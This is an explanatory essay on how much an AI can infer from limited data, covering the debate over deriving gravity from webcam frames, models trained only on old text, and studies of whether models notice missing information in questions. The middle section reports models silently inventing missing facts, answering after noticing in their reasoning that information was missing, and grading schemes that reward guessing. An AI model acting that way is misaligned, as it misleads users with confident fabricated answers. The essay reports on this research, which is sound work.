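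p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

which is never more than 1/2. A lucky bit can do better. If p is 0.01 and a 1 arrives, you eliminate 99 per cent of the probability at once. But you should expect this only one time in a hundred, and the average is about 2 per cent.

At the maximum rate, twenty bits could single out one hypothesis in a million. The first grid in the story could in principle single out one in 2⁴¹⁹⁴³⁰⁴, a number with more than 1.2 million digits. Yudkowsky argues that a limit this high hardly restricts anyone. He compares the scientists in his story with Solomonoff induction, the uncomputable method that weighs every possible program by its length, and thinks they fall far short of it.

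A reasoner can learn at the maximum rate, though, only if every bit is relevant to the question. Yudkowsky himself says that a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with across the worlds you think possible. The exact pattern of freckles on an apple's skin could fill a megabyte without depending on whether gravity gets weaker with distance, and by the data processing inequality, thinking about the freckles for longer wouldn't help. How much a video could teach a reasoner about gravity therefore depends much less on its total number of bits than on how many of them would be different if the law of gravity were different.

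### Two apples and a webcam

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal tried to work this out in 2023. He took Yudkowsky to mean that three frames would make Newton's theory highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of some grass would make general relativity fairly likely. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, and titotal acknowledges other readings. But he points out that a monkey with a typewriter could also produce the equations of gravity, so he thinks the question is whether the frames give the reasoner any grounds for using those equations.

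He accepts that a few frames could reveal a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, patterns near the middle of the red patch move further than those near the edges. Some disappear at one edge while new ones appear at the other. A good reasoner could guess from this that the patch is a solid, three-dimensional object. But each new frame soon adds less than the one before, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing.

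The attraction between two apples is far too weak for a webcam to detect. If each has a mass of 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, Newton's law gives a force of

F = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. titotal gives 2 × 10⁻¹² for both the force and the acceleration, so he seems to have forgotten to divide by 0.1, and his acceleration is about ten times too small. This affects his other figures:

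| | His figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Distance each apple moves in 10 seconds | 0.1 nanometres | 1.3 nanometres |
| Time until they collide in empty space | 5 days | about 30 hours |

His point still holds after the correction. If each pixel covers half a millimetre, the gap between the apples shrinks by about a 200,000th of a pixel in ten seconds. He estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, which is over seven billion times the attraction. More footage would average out random gusts, but two apples side by side also change the airflow between them, which could push them together just as gravity would. Statisticians would say the attraction isn't identified without an assumption about the air.

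The video would show two apples of slightly different mass falling at the same rate, straight down and not towards each other. To someone who has never heard of the Earth, this looks like evidence that masses don't attract. Perhaps the ground pulls on everything equally, or the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, or things naturally accelerate. To prefer Newton's explanation, the reasoner has to suppose there is an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture.

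Even a reasoner who guessed that masses attract wouldn't know how the force depends on distance. Near the Earth's surface, gravity weakens by about 3 parts in 10 million for each metre of height under Newton's inverse-square law, and would weaken by about 5 parts in 10 million under an inverse-cube law. A webcam that measured the apple's acceleration to within 1 per cent could not detect the difference. General relativity would be even harder to infer, because its prediction for a falling apple differs from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion. Astronomers distinguished the two theories by measuring Mercury's orbit, which turns about a hundredth of a degree more per century than Newton's theory predicts, and by photographing stars near the sun during an eclipse.

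At the end of his post, titotal reveals that the apple and the grass in his pictures are computer graphics. The programs that drew them contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so a reasoner that deduced general relativity from the pictures would be wrong about the world they show.

### What can be said for the superintelligence

One reply is that Newton's theory should not be the default. Newton's theory and general relativity fit an apple's fall equally well, so a reasoner's preference between them depends on its prior. Newton's law looks simpler to us, but the equations of general relativity are short too, at least for someone who already knows the geometry of curved spaces. This reply is reasonable for a reasoner that knows what Einstein knew about light, but it is hard to see why one with only three pictures to explain would think of bending space.

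The pictures do record light, though, which may be a better clue to relativity than the apple's fall. Einstein reached the theory by thinking about electromagnetism, and a photograph of a wet apple shows shadows, reflections and refraction. But a webcam reduces the light at each point to three numbers, for red, green and blue. A reasoner that doesn't know what the three filters let through can't recover much of a spectrum from those numbers.

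Another argument is that the laws of physics might fit in a kilobyte, while a picture can contain megabytes. But a hypothesis that predicts the picture's pixels also has to specify a planet, an apple, a camera and where they all are, which takes far more space than the laws do.

Finding a short hypothesis can also be much harder than writing it down. There are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible programs of 64 bytes. If every atom in the observable universe had checked a billion programs a second since the Big Bang, they would have checked only about 10¹⁰⁷. Any physical reasoner would need a way to try the more promising programs first. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem by assuming unlimited computing power, so it is a poor guide to what a physical machine could do.

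The cleverest reply about the computer graphics is that even an animator must live in a world that contains apples, cameras and people who build AI systems, and such worlds are presumably rare among all those that mathematics allows. A reasoner might therefore work out which laws permit chemistry and life, and favour those. General relativity could then be among its hypotheses, but a great many others would remain.

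### Thinking of it, testing it and looking it up

Much of the dispute comes from failing to distinguish between thinking of a hypothesis and confirming it. Yudkowsky is probably right about the first. The accelerating spaceship that titotal offers as an alternative to gravity is very close to Einstein's starting idea, that someone in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. A reasoner that noticed that both explanations fit the video equally well would have taken Einstein's first step.

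But a reasoner may gain little from merely considering a hypothesis. If it gives general relativity a probability of one in a billion, it needs about 30 bits of supporting evidence to reach even odds. A webcam pointed at an apple supplies almost none, since Newton's theory predicts practically the same pixels. Likewise, in the story, a planet full of geniuses still had two leading theories after ten years of work, until 128 new bits eliminated one.

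It also matters whether the reasoner can choose what to observe. To measure the gravitational attraction between ordinary objects in 1798, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a finely balanced rod and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Passively recording everyday scenes with a camera would not produce the same data. A superintelligence would presumably design a better experiment in far less time, but someone would still have to carry it out.

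Finally, the two writers seem to imagine reasoners with different amounts of background knowledge. The people in Yudkowsky's story start with all of Earth's mathematics and physics, and they later learn most of what they know about the aliens' physics from the aliens' own experiments. The reasoner in titotal's reply has only the pictures, though titotal says no real AI would be so restricted. A model trained on internet text doesn't need the apple to learn general relativity, because its training data includes textbooks that explain it.

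So the claim about three frames holds up only in its weakest form, that the superintelligence would have general relativity somewhere on a long list. Yudkowsky's broader claim, that people learn much less from data than they could, is much easier to believe, and the history of general relativity gives it some support.

### Einstein's jump

When Einstein began work on gravity in 1907, hardly any data contradicted Newton. According to Zahavy (2026) in *LLMs can't jump*, a Google DeepMind paper, the only known anomaly was the extra turning of Mercury's orbit. Astronomers explained it with a hypothetical planet they called Vulcan.

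Einstein started from a fact that everybody already accepted. Mass resists acceleration, and mass also determines how strongly gravity pulls. In symbols,

mᵢ × acceleration = m_g × g,

where mᵢ is the mass that resists and m_g is the mass that gravity acts on. If the two are equal they cancel, and everything falls at the same rate. Newton had checked this to one part in a thousand, and by Einstein's time others had checked it to one part in a billion. In Newton's theory it is a coincidence. Einstein imagined a man falling off a roof, who would feel no gravity while he fell, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. Physicists call this the equivalence principle.

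Zahavy argues that this principle had to come from abduction, which he calls the jump, because neither induction nor deduction could have produced it. An AI system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found the errors in Newton's theory close to zero, and might have added a planet like Vulcan to fix the remaining one. The principle was also a new premise, so it couldn't have been deduced. Zahavy thinks Einstein made the jump by imagining physical sensations, and that large language models are "structurally incapable" of it because they have only text. He says they could do the later work if they were given Einstein's premises. He proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds to act in, where they could cut the cable of a lift and see what happens inside.

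The history supports Yudkowsky's point that a great discovery can require very little anomalous data, but Einstein had plenty of ordinary data. Besides the measurements of falling bodies, he could draw on two centuries of astronomy, the equations of electromagnetism, and experiments that had failed to find any change in the speed of light as the Earth moved. His friend Marcel Grossmann helped him with the mathematics of curvature, which Bernhard Riemann had worked out decades earlier.

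Thinking also led Einstein to a wrong theory. In 1913 he and Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them because they mistakenly believed the equations didn't agree with Newton's for weak gravity. They published different equations, which Einstein spent two years trying to justify. By the summer of 1915 he knew these gave the wrong orbit for Mercury, which was one of his reasons for abandoning them. On 18 November he announced that his new equations gave the right orbit, and a week later he had the final theory. The single anomaly in Mercury's orbit may not have inspired general relativity, but it helped Einstein tell a wrong version from a right one.

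The history isn't evidence of what language models can do, and the argument about them is much weaker. Zahavy relies on the orbit experiment and on studies in which models struggled with arithmetic, but a model's failure at one task doesn't establish that no such model could ever succeed. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues say in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) that the model did this by combining techniques from two fields of mathematics, and they conclude that there is probably no fundamental limit on AI creativity. This doesn't refute the argument about general relativity, which is limited to the physical sciences. Shalyt and colleagues had found no AI system that introduced a successful new principle or mathematical framework in physics.

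### Planck and the price of being wrong

In an August 2026 reply, *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, Balani and Panda accept that models can't make the jump but give a different reason. Their example is Max Planck, who in 1900 introduced the idea behind quantum theory without imagining any physical sensations.

Planck was studying the light that hot objects give off. In classical physics, each way that light can vibrate has the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. There is no upper limit to the frequencies, so a hot object should give off an infinite amount of energy. Planck assumed instead that energy comes in packets of size

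E = hν,

where ν is the frequency and h is a new constant. The average energy then becomes

hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1).

At low frequencies, the average energy is almost exactly kT, as before. At a frequency where one packet's energy is ten times kT, the average is only about 1/2,200 of kT. High frequencies therefore contribute very little, and the total is finite.

Balani and Panda also mention another critic, Zheng-Xin, who objects that there is more than one route to general relativity. The physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations mostly by deduction, starting from special relativity and quantum theory. Together, the two examples make it hard to argue that a reasoner needs a real or simulated body to discover new physics.

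The paper proposes that a system can invent a truly new premise only if it suffers a physical penalty for its errors, with larger penalties for larger errors. It argues that language models lack this penalty, since they use the same amount of energy whether their answers are right or wrong. It also presents a theorem that the uncertainty in a model's output depends only on the model, its settings and the text it has received, not on whether the answer is true. In an experiment the paper cites, the accuracy of a model with 70 billion parameters fell from 100 per cent on familiar facts to 17 per cent on unfamiliar physics problems, while its measured uncertainty barely changed.

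The experiment is a good reason not to trust that model's confidence, but it doesn't show that making wrong answers use more electricity would help. The theorem would apply to any reasoner whose confidence depends on its current state and evidence, which presumably includes Planck. The extra electricity use might signal an error, but it wouldn't indicate what to try instead. Balani and Panda describe two experiments that could count against their theory but say they haven't done either.

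Their history is also doubtful. They write that there was no dataset to compress and that the infinite prediction drove Planck to his new premise. Historians usually give more weight to infrared measurements that contradicted the formula Planck had been defending. He heard about them in October 1900, quickly found a formula that fitted them, and then introduced the packets to derive that formula. Physicists did not call the infinite prediction the "ultraviolet catastrophe" until 1911. Planck's case may therefore better illustrate how a few new measurements can help someone who knows the theory well.

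Einstein's case causes trouble for the price theory too. Newton's theory made no infinite predictions about gravity, and its one known error was tiny.

### Models that have read only old books

Researchers can test whether a model could have discovered general relativity by training one on old text. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed this in February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, the test is to train an AI system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it can reach general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would count a system that passed as having general intelligence.

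The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and a paper on how gravity bends light in 1911. A model with everything in print by 1911 could have read about the principle, and would mainly have to find the mathematics. To test whether a model could come up with the principle itself, the cutoff would have to be before 1907.

Researchers have to train a new model from scratch rather than tell a current one to forget everything after a certain date. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), that instruction doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when the knowledge bears on the question only indirectly.

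Michael Hla, an independent researcher, did this with text from before 1900. His model, Machina Mirabilis, has 3.3 billion parameters, and the standard version learned from about 22 billion tokens. Hla gave the model the puzzles instead of leaving it to find them. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report based on an article in *Nature*, says that Hla described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about the lift, so the prompt supplied much of the conceptual leap to general relativity.

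The model mostly failed. It once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the light quanta Einstein proposed in 1905. More often it imitated the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena. Even the good answer is hard to interpret, because Hla reports on the page for a later version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, that the standard training data included some text from after 1900. The later version starts from a model trained on stricter data.

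In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, talkie, which came out in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. They mention Hassabis's question as one that such models could help answer, but they tested the more modest question of whether a model trained only on text from before digital computers could learn to program.

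Levine and colleagues showed the model a few short Python programs, asked it to write others and gave it 100 attempts at each. It solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. For its best answer, it was shown a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. They think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but every other character of the answer was already in the example.

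Keeping later knowledge out of the training data has been difficult. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The released version has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Later text can get in because old books can have modern introductions or footnotes, and library records sometimes give the wrong date. This is a serious problem for a test of discovery, because a single page about Einstein could contain the whole answer.

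Researchers have looked for leaks by measuring how likely a model rates descriptions of historical events. For talkie, the likelihood drops for events after 1930, as expected. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, found a similar drop in models with no such cutoff. One of them had trained on a collection that included the history used in the test. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses a more direct check. It asks questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 and treats correct answers about events after the cutoff as signs of a leak.

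These failures are only weak evidence against AI in general, because the models are small by current standards and their training text is poor. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages was only 30 per cent as efficient as training on transcriptions made by people, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. A success would be much more informative, provided that nobody could trace it to a leak. In April the team hoped to release a model comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, by the summer. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

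### More ideas than tests

A model that does have new ideas will also have a lot of wrong ones. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, consider statements that a model's training data make plausible but don't settle. If a share γ of the model's guesses of this kind are true, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods is

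γ / (1 − γ).

There is one falsehood for every discovery when γ is one half, and there are 99 when γ is one in a hundred. The formula holds for any method of learning from the data, however sophisticated. A more capable reasoner may be better at picking guesses that are likely to be true, but if its data don't determine which ones are true, it needs an experiment to find out.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA that would have a given effect. They counted a model's correct answer as a discovery if researchers first published it after the model's cutoff. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. One explanation is that when many facts have been seen only once, there are probably many more that nobody has seen yet.

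Shalyt and colleagues think that in physics, coming up with new ideas is easy and the hard part is judging which are worth testing. Good physicists seem to have a feel for this, but they rarely write it down, so models have little to learn it from.

If AI reduces the work of producing hypotheses more than the work of testing them, untested hypotheses should pile up. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk.

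## Do AI models notice when a question lacks the information needed to answer it?

A reasoner that can't supply a missing fact can still point out that it is missing. Researchers test whether AI models do this by giving them missing-premise questions, which look solvable but omit a fact needed to answer them. They usually make these questions by deleting a necessary fact from a solvable problem and checking that more than one answer is now possible.

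For example, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, took a problem about a maths contest with ten questions, where a right answer earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 2. Olivia answers all ten and scores 29. If she got c of them right, then

5c − 2(10 − c) = 29,

so c is 7. They then deleted the numbers of points. Olivia may still have got 7 right, but if a right answer earns 12 points and a wrong one loses 1, she got only 3 right. The check is necessary because some questions keep a certain answer after losing a fact, like Levesque's puzzle about Jack, Anne and George.

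There are three reasonable ways to respond to the shortened problem:

- Ask what the scoring rule is.
- Answer conditionally. If a right answer earns a points and a wrong one loses b, Olivia got (29 + 10b)/(a + b) right.
- Abstain, by saying that the problem doesn't contain enough information.

Many studies count all three responses as abstention because none of them gives a definite number. Researchers don't want the model to make up a scoring rule and say that Olivia got 7 right.

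Some of these questions are arguably answerable. In another of Tong and colleagues' problems, [n] means the sum of the factors of n, and the task is to find 11. The original defined [n] for every positive integer, but the altered version defines it only for numbers below 10. Most people would assume that the definition also applies to larger numbers, so that [11] is 12 and the answer is [12], or 28. The benchmark counts this as a failure, but it seems a sensible way to read the question.

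### How often models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models abstain from answering when they should, using more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Some questions lacked a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it. Others had a false premise, depended on taste or had no known answer. Abstention was nearly perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer, and close to zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made almost no difference, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. These scores are approximate, because another language model classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels 88 per cent of the time.

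The medical result may be less bad than it looks. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a 30-billion-parameter model could correctly answer roughly 60 to 70 per cent of cases from the same medical dataset using only the incomplete details, so a guess was often right even though the details didn't determine the answer.

*Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, by Huang, Qin and colleagues (August 2025), tested five reasoning models on 1,311 incomplete maths problems. The models, which write out long working before they answer, were DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 Plus, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 and Grok 3 mini. When a premise was missing, they asked for information about a quarter of the time if the prompt contained only the problem, and about half the time if it also told them to ask when they needed to. They asked about complete problems at most 8 per cent of the time, so they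 weren't asking at random.

In May 2026, Gu, Li and colleagues reported in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* that frontier models abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4 per cent of under-specified questions, although they did well on solvable ones. The lowest figure is also the score they give for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model, so "frontier" is too strong a term for part of this range.

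Tong and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 274 questions that people had checked. A response earned 100 points for asking for the missing information, 75 for a conditional answer, 50 for abstaining, 25 for openly stating an invented assumption and 0 for inventing one silently. GPT-5 averaged 20, which was the best score among the existing models they compared but less than the 25 it would have earned by openly stating an invented assumption every time.

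Models do better when they are told they can ask for missing information. Huang, Zhang and colleagues let models request missing values one at a time in 5,251 problems from mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and several open models, with some tests also run on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Recent models solved school maths problems with missing numbers so reliably that the researchers had to write harder ones. GPT-5's low score in the other study is therefore probably partly because it treats a question as complete by default. Better models than all of these now exist, so the scores may not apply to the ones people currently use.

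Even when they could ask questions, models underestimated how much information was missing. Olivia's problem lacks two numbers, the points earned for a right answer and the points lost for a wrong one. A model that asks only for the first, and is told it is 5, still can't tell whether she got 7 right (if a wrong answer loses 2) or 9 right (if it loses 16). In logic puzzles with two missing facts, the models underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. In all the subjects, they often stopped asking too early. They solved the logic puzzles when the researchers supplied every missing fact, so the difficulty was in working out what information they needed.

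People seem to be better than AI models at noticing missing information. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 83 people, who had to mark each question as answerable or "not definitively answerable". They recognised the unanswerable questions at a rate well above chance and spent about as long on them as on the others. Every reasoning model in the study abstained less reliably than the people did. The comparison slightly favours the people, who chose between two buttons while the models had to write a response. However, the prompt did warn the models that information might be missing.

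### Does more reasoning help?

More reasoning mostly doesn't help models recognise missing information, and it often makes them worse at it. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off a model called s1.1 after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens of reasoning and made it answer. With larger limits, it was more accurate on solvable maths problems, but it abstained on unsolvable ones no more often in one dataset and less often in another. A version of DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern, while OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

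Training a model to reason has a similar effect. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the reasoning versions abstained 24 per cent less on average. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared reasoning and ordinary versions from six model families and also found the reasoning versions worse at abstaining.

Huang, Qin and colleagues trained two copies of the same small model on examples of solving complete problems and asking about incomplete ones. The first copy's examples contained only the final responses, while the second's also included the reasoning. On the easier of two test sets, the first copy responded with a question to 78 per cent of problems with a missing premise, and the second to only 57 per cent. The second copy solved more of the complete problems, 81 per cent compared with 73.

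When the five models in the same study got a bare problem with a missing premise and didn't ask about it, they also thought for 1.1 to 2.6 times as long as they did on complete problems. The researchers read the reasoning of the two models that reveal it, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Plus. In about three quarters of these failures, the two models made assumptions to fill the gap.

Reasoning does help when a model has the facts but hasn't worked out the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten attempts it always answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out and correctly finds one. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, and longer reasoning wouldn't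 have helped it find the right one.

### Noticing the gap and acting on it

A model can fail to abstain because it doesn't notice that anything is missing, or because it notices and answers anyway. Gu and colleagues separated the two by having another model read the reasoning for signs that it had recognised the gap. Their figures for two open models, in percentages of under-specified questions, work out as follows:

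| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't notice the gap | 55 | 47 |
| Noticed, but answered anyway | 27 | 32 |
| Abstained | 19 | 21 |

When they noticed that a question lacked necessary information, both models abstained only about 40 per cent of the time. Failing to notice was more common than noticing and answering anyway. Even if the models had abstained every time they noticed, they would still have answered about half of the unanswerable questions.

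Huang, Qin and colleagues found a smaller share of failures in which the model had recognised in its reasoning that it needed to ask. This was true of roughly a fifth of the cases where DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Plus failed to ask about a missing premise. In one case, the model concluded that it should request more details, drafted a question for the user, and then gave a definite answer. The true share may be higher, because the researchers checked only the first ten steps of long reasoning passages.

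Models that notice missing information tend to do so early. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify the gap. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a 2025 paper on reasoning models, concludes that the models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

### Why guessing pays

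Kalai and colleagues blame much of this on grading. Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores less than abstaining. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, is right about one time in 365, so it earns about 1/365 of a point on average. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

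Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the remaining 40, one abstains, while the other guesses and gets 4 right. The model that guesses gives 36 wrong answers, but developers who choose the model with the higher score will choose it, because it scores 64 and the other scores 60.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only if they are more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

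p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. Abstaining scores zero, so answering pays only above the threshold.

| Confidence needed | Points lost for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent threshold, but this must be a slip, because a penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67 per cent. With the correct penalty of 3, the guesser in the example scores 64 − 3 × 36 = −44 points, and the model that abstained still scores 60. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies the same rule to systems that answer questions from a company's documents, but uses a penalty of 4, which sets the threshold at 80 per cent.

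There is some direct evidence that rewarding only right answers makes models worse at handling questions with missing information. Kirichenko and colleagues tested versions of Tülu 3, an open model, from each stage of its training and found that it abstained less often after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Tong and colleagues rewarded models only for solving problems that included all the necessary information. On their 100-point scale for missing premises, one model's score fell from 23 to 9 and a larger model's fell from 29 to 5. Both had some earlier training on the researchers' own data, and forgetting it may explain part of the drop. A third model, which lacked that earlier training, rose from 3 to 6.

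Better grading wouldn't fix everything, because a model's confidence may not match its chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a rescaled version of the same grading rule to train models, makes this point. A model trained on hundreds of contests with the same scoring rule could be 95 per cent confident that Olivia got 7 right, and would answer even at the 90 per cent threshold. Its training also needs to include some questions where the usual assumption is wrong or where the correct response is to ask for the missing information.

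### Training models to ask or abstain

In 2026 several groups trained models on such questions. Gu and colleagues taught their two models to begin by judging whether a question was answerable, and to stop immediately if it wasn't. They call this Judge-Then-Solve. They also tried a simpler remedy, a prompt telling the untrained models to check for missing information first. The table gives percentages:

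| | DeepSeek: abstains when it should | DeepSeek: right on complete questions | Qwen3: abstains when it should | Qwen3: right on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.6 | 91.8 | 21.1 | 97.5 |
| With the prompt | 52.7 | 89.1 | 65.8 | 94.0 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5 | 86.8 | 72.4 | 93.4 |

After the training, both models abstained more than 99 per cent of the time when they noticed a gap. But Qwen3 still failed to notice about 27 per cent of the gaps, and for that model the training was less than 7 points better than the prompt. Both trained models also refused to answer some answerable questions, about 8 per cent for DeepSeek and 5 per cent for Qwen3. Those refusals may be worth accepting in medical advice but not in homework help.

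Tong and colleagues wanted models to do more than refuse. They generated 120,000 training problems and gave a reward of 1 for asking about the missing premise, 0.6 for a conditional answer and 0.3 for abstaining, with penalties for assumptions, whether stated or not. Their three models scored between 52 and 57 on the 100-point scale, well above GPT-5's 20. Models trained only to say "I don't know" scored between 49 and 51, so the more elaborate rewards added 2 to 8 points. The training rewards were based on the same scale, so the comparison with GPT-5 somewhat favours the trained models. On a standard set of school maths problems, the trained models scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower than models trained only on complete problems.

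Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded models for stopping their reasoning once they had established whether information was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7 per cent on average and the reasoning became 44 per cent shorter, while the models kept most of their ability to answer complete questions. This fits the finding that models often detect a gap early but dismiss it as they continue reasoning. The models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the method may work differently on larger ones.

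Asking for missing information is useful only if the model can use the reply. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models in conversations of up to four turns. If a model correctly reported that information was missing, a simulated user supplied it, and the model could earn a further reward by solving the problem. The reward for spotting the gap halved with each turn the model delayed, and the model was penalised for asking about a complete problem. Training raised the share of gaps that one model with 1.5 billion parameters detected from 5 to 91 per cent, and the share of incomplete problems it solved from 2 to 62 per cent.

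In all four studies, much of the training data came from problems that researchers had deliberately made incomplete, often by deleting a single fact. People leave things out in messier ways, and they don't always know the missing fact when asked. Qiu and colleagues report that their models coped with noisy replies, but during training the simulated user always supplied the right fact after a correct request. If Olivia's father doesn't know the scoring rule, the most helpful response is probably a conditional answer. Tong and colleagues reward such answers, but they train models to give only one reply, so the models don't practise asking first and then giving a conditional answer if the user doesn't know.

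## How can a machine that follows its instructions exactly be wrong?

A language model may answer that Olivia got 7 questions right even though nobody gave it the scoring rule. When this happens, the computer running the model is usually working perfectly, which seems odd to people who think computers don't make mistakes. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, argued that the claim "machines cannot make mistakes" confuses errors of functioning with errors of conclusion.

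An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine depart from its design. The abstract machines that philosophers like to discuss are mathematical fictions with no parts that could break, so by definition they never make errors of functioning. An error of conclusion is a false output from a machine that is working as designed, and even an abstract machine can make one. Turing's simplest example is a machine that repeatedly types "0 = 1". His more realistic example is a machine that reasons by induction, whose conclusions will sometimes be false however well it works.

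Errors of conclusion can arise only when somebody gives the output a meaning. "0 = 1" is false as arithmetic, but it may well be true if a printer's manual lists it as the code for "out of paper".

Turing's paper contains another example. In a sample conversation illustrating his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, someone asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and after about 30 seconds gets the reply 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721, though the mistake may be a joke or a misprint. The reply would be an error from an adding machine, but it could be the right output from a machine playing the imitation game. Turing says later in the paper that such a machine would deliberately make mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would give it away.

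Turing told the London Mathematical Society in a lecture on 20 February 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," as quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*. He was thinking of theorems like his own of 1936, which imply that a machine that never gives a false answer must leave some mathematical questions unanswered. Outside mathematics, too, a machine that only made deductions from true premises would never be wrong, but it would leave some questions unanswered, such as what the weather will be tomorrow.

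The mistaken belief that a working computer must be right can do great harm, as it did in the Horizon cases, where British courts convicted people using evidence from faulty accounting software.

### Making physical parts behave like logic

Logic uses the values true and false, but a chip represents them with voltages, which can also take any value in between. Turing wrote that, strictly speaking, no machine jumps from one definite state to another, because "everything really moves continuously." He compared a computer to a set of light switches, which pass through intermediate positions that people can ignore for most purposes.

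Engineers make this safe with noise margins. In the older family of chips mentioned earlier, these are the voltages that count as low and high:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| A component must send | at most 0.4 volts | at least 2.4 volts |
| A component must accept | anything up to 0.8 volts | anything from 2.0 volts |

Suppose each wire adds 0.3 volts of interference. A low signal that leaves one component at 0.4 volts reaches the next at 0.7. That still counts as low, so the second component sends out a fresh signal of 0.4 volts or less. The signal can pass through a million components this way and still be low. If the components just passed on the voltage they received, it would reach 1.0 after two wires, which counts as neither low nor high.

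Most physical systems don't correct themselves like this. Turing wrote that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. A computer's future is far easier to predict from its present state because its components remove small disturbances before they grow.

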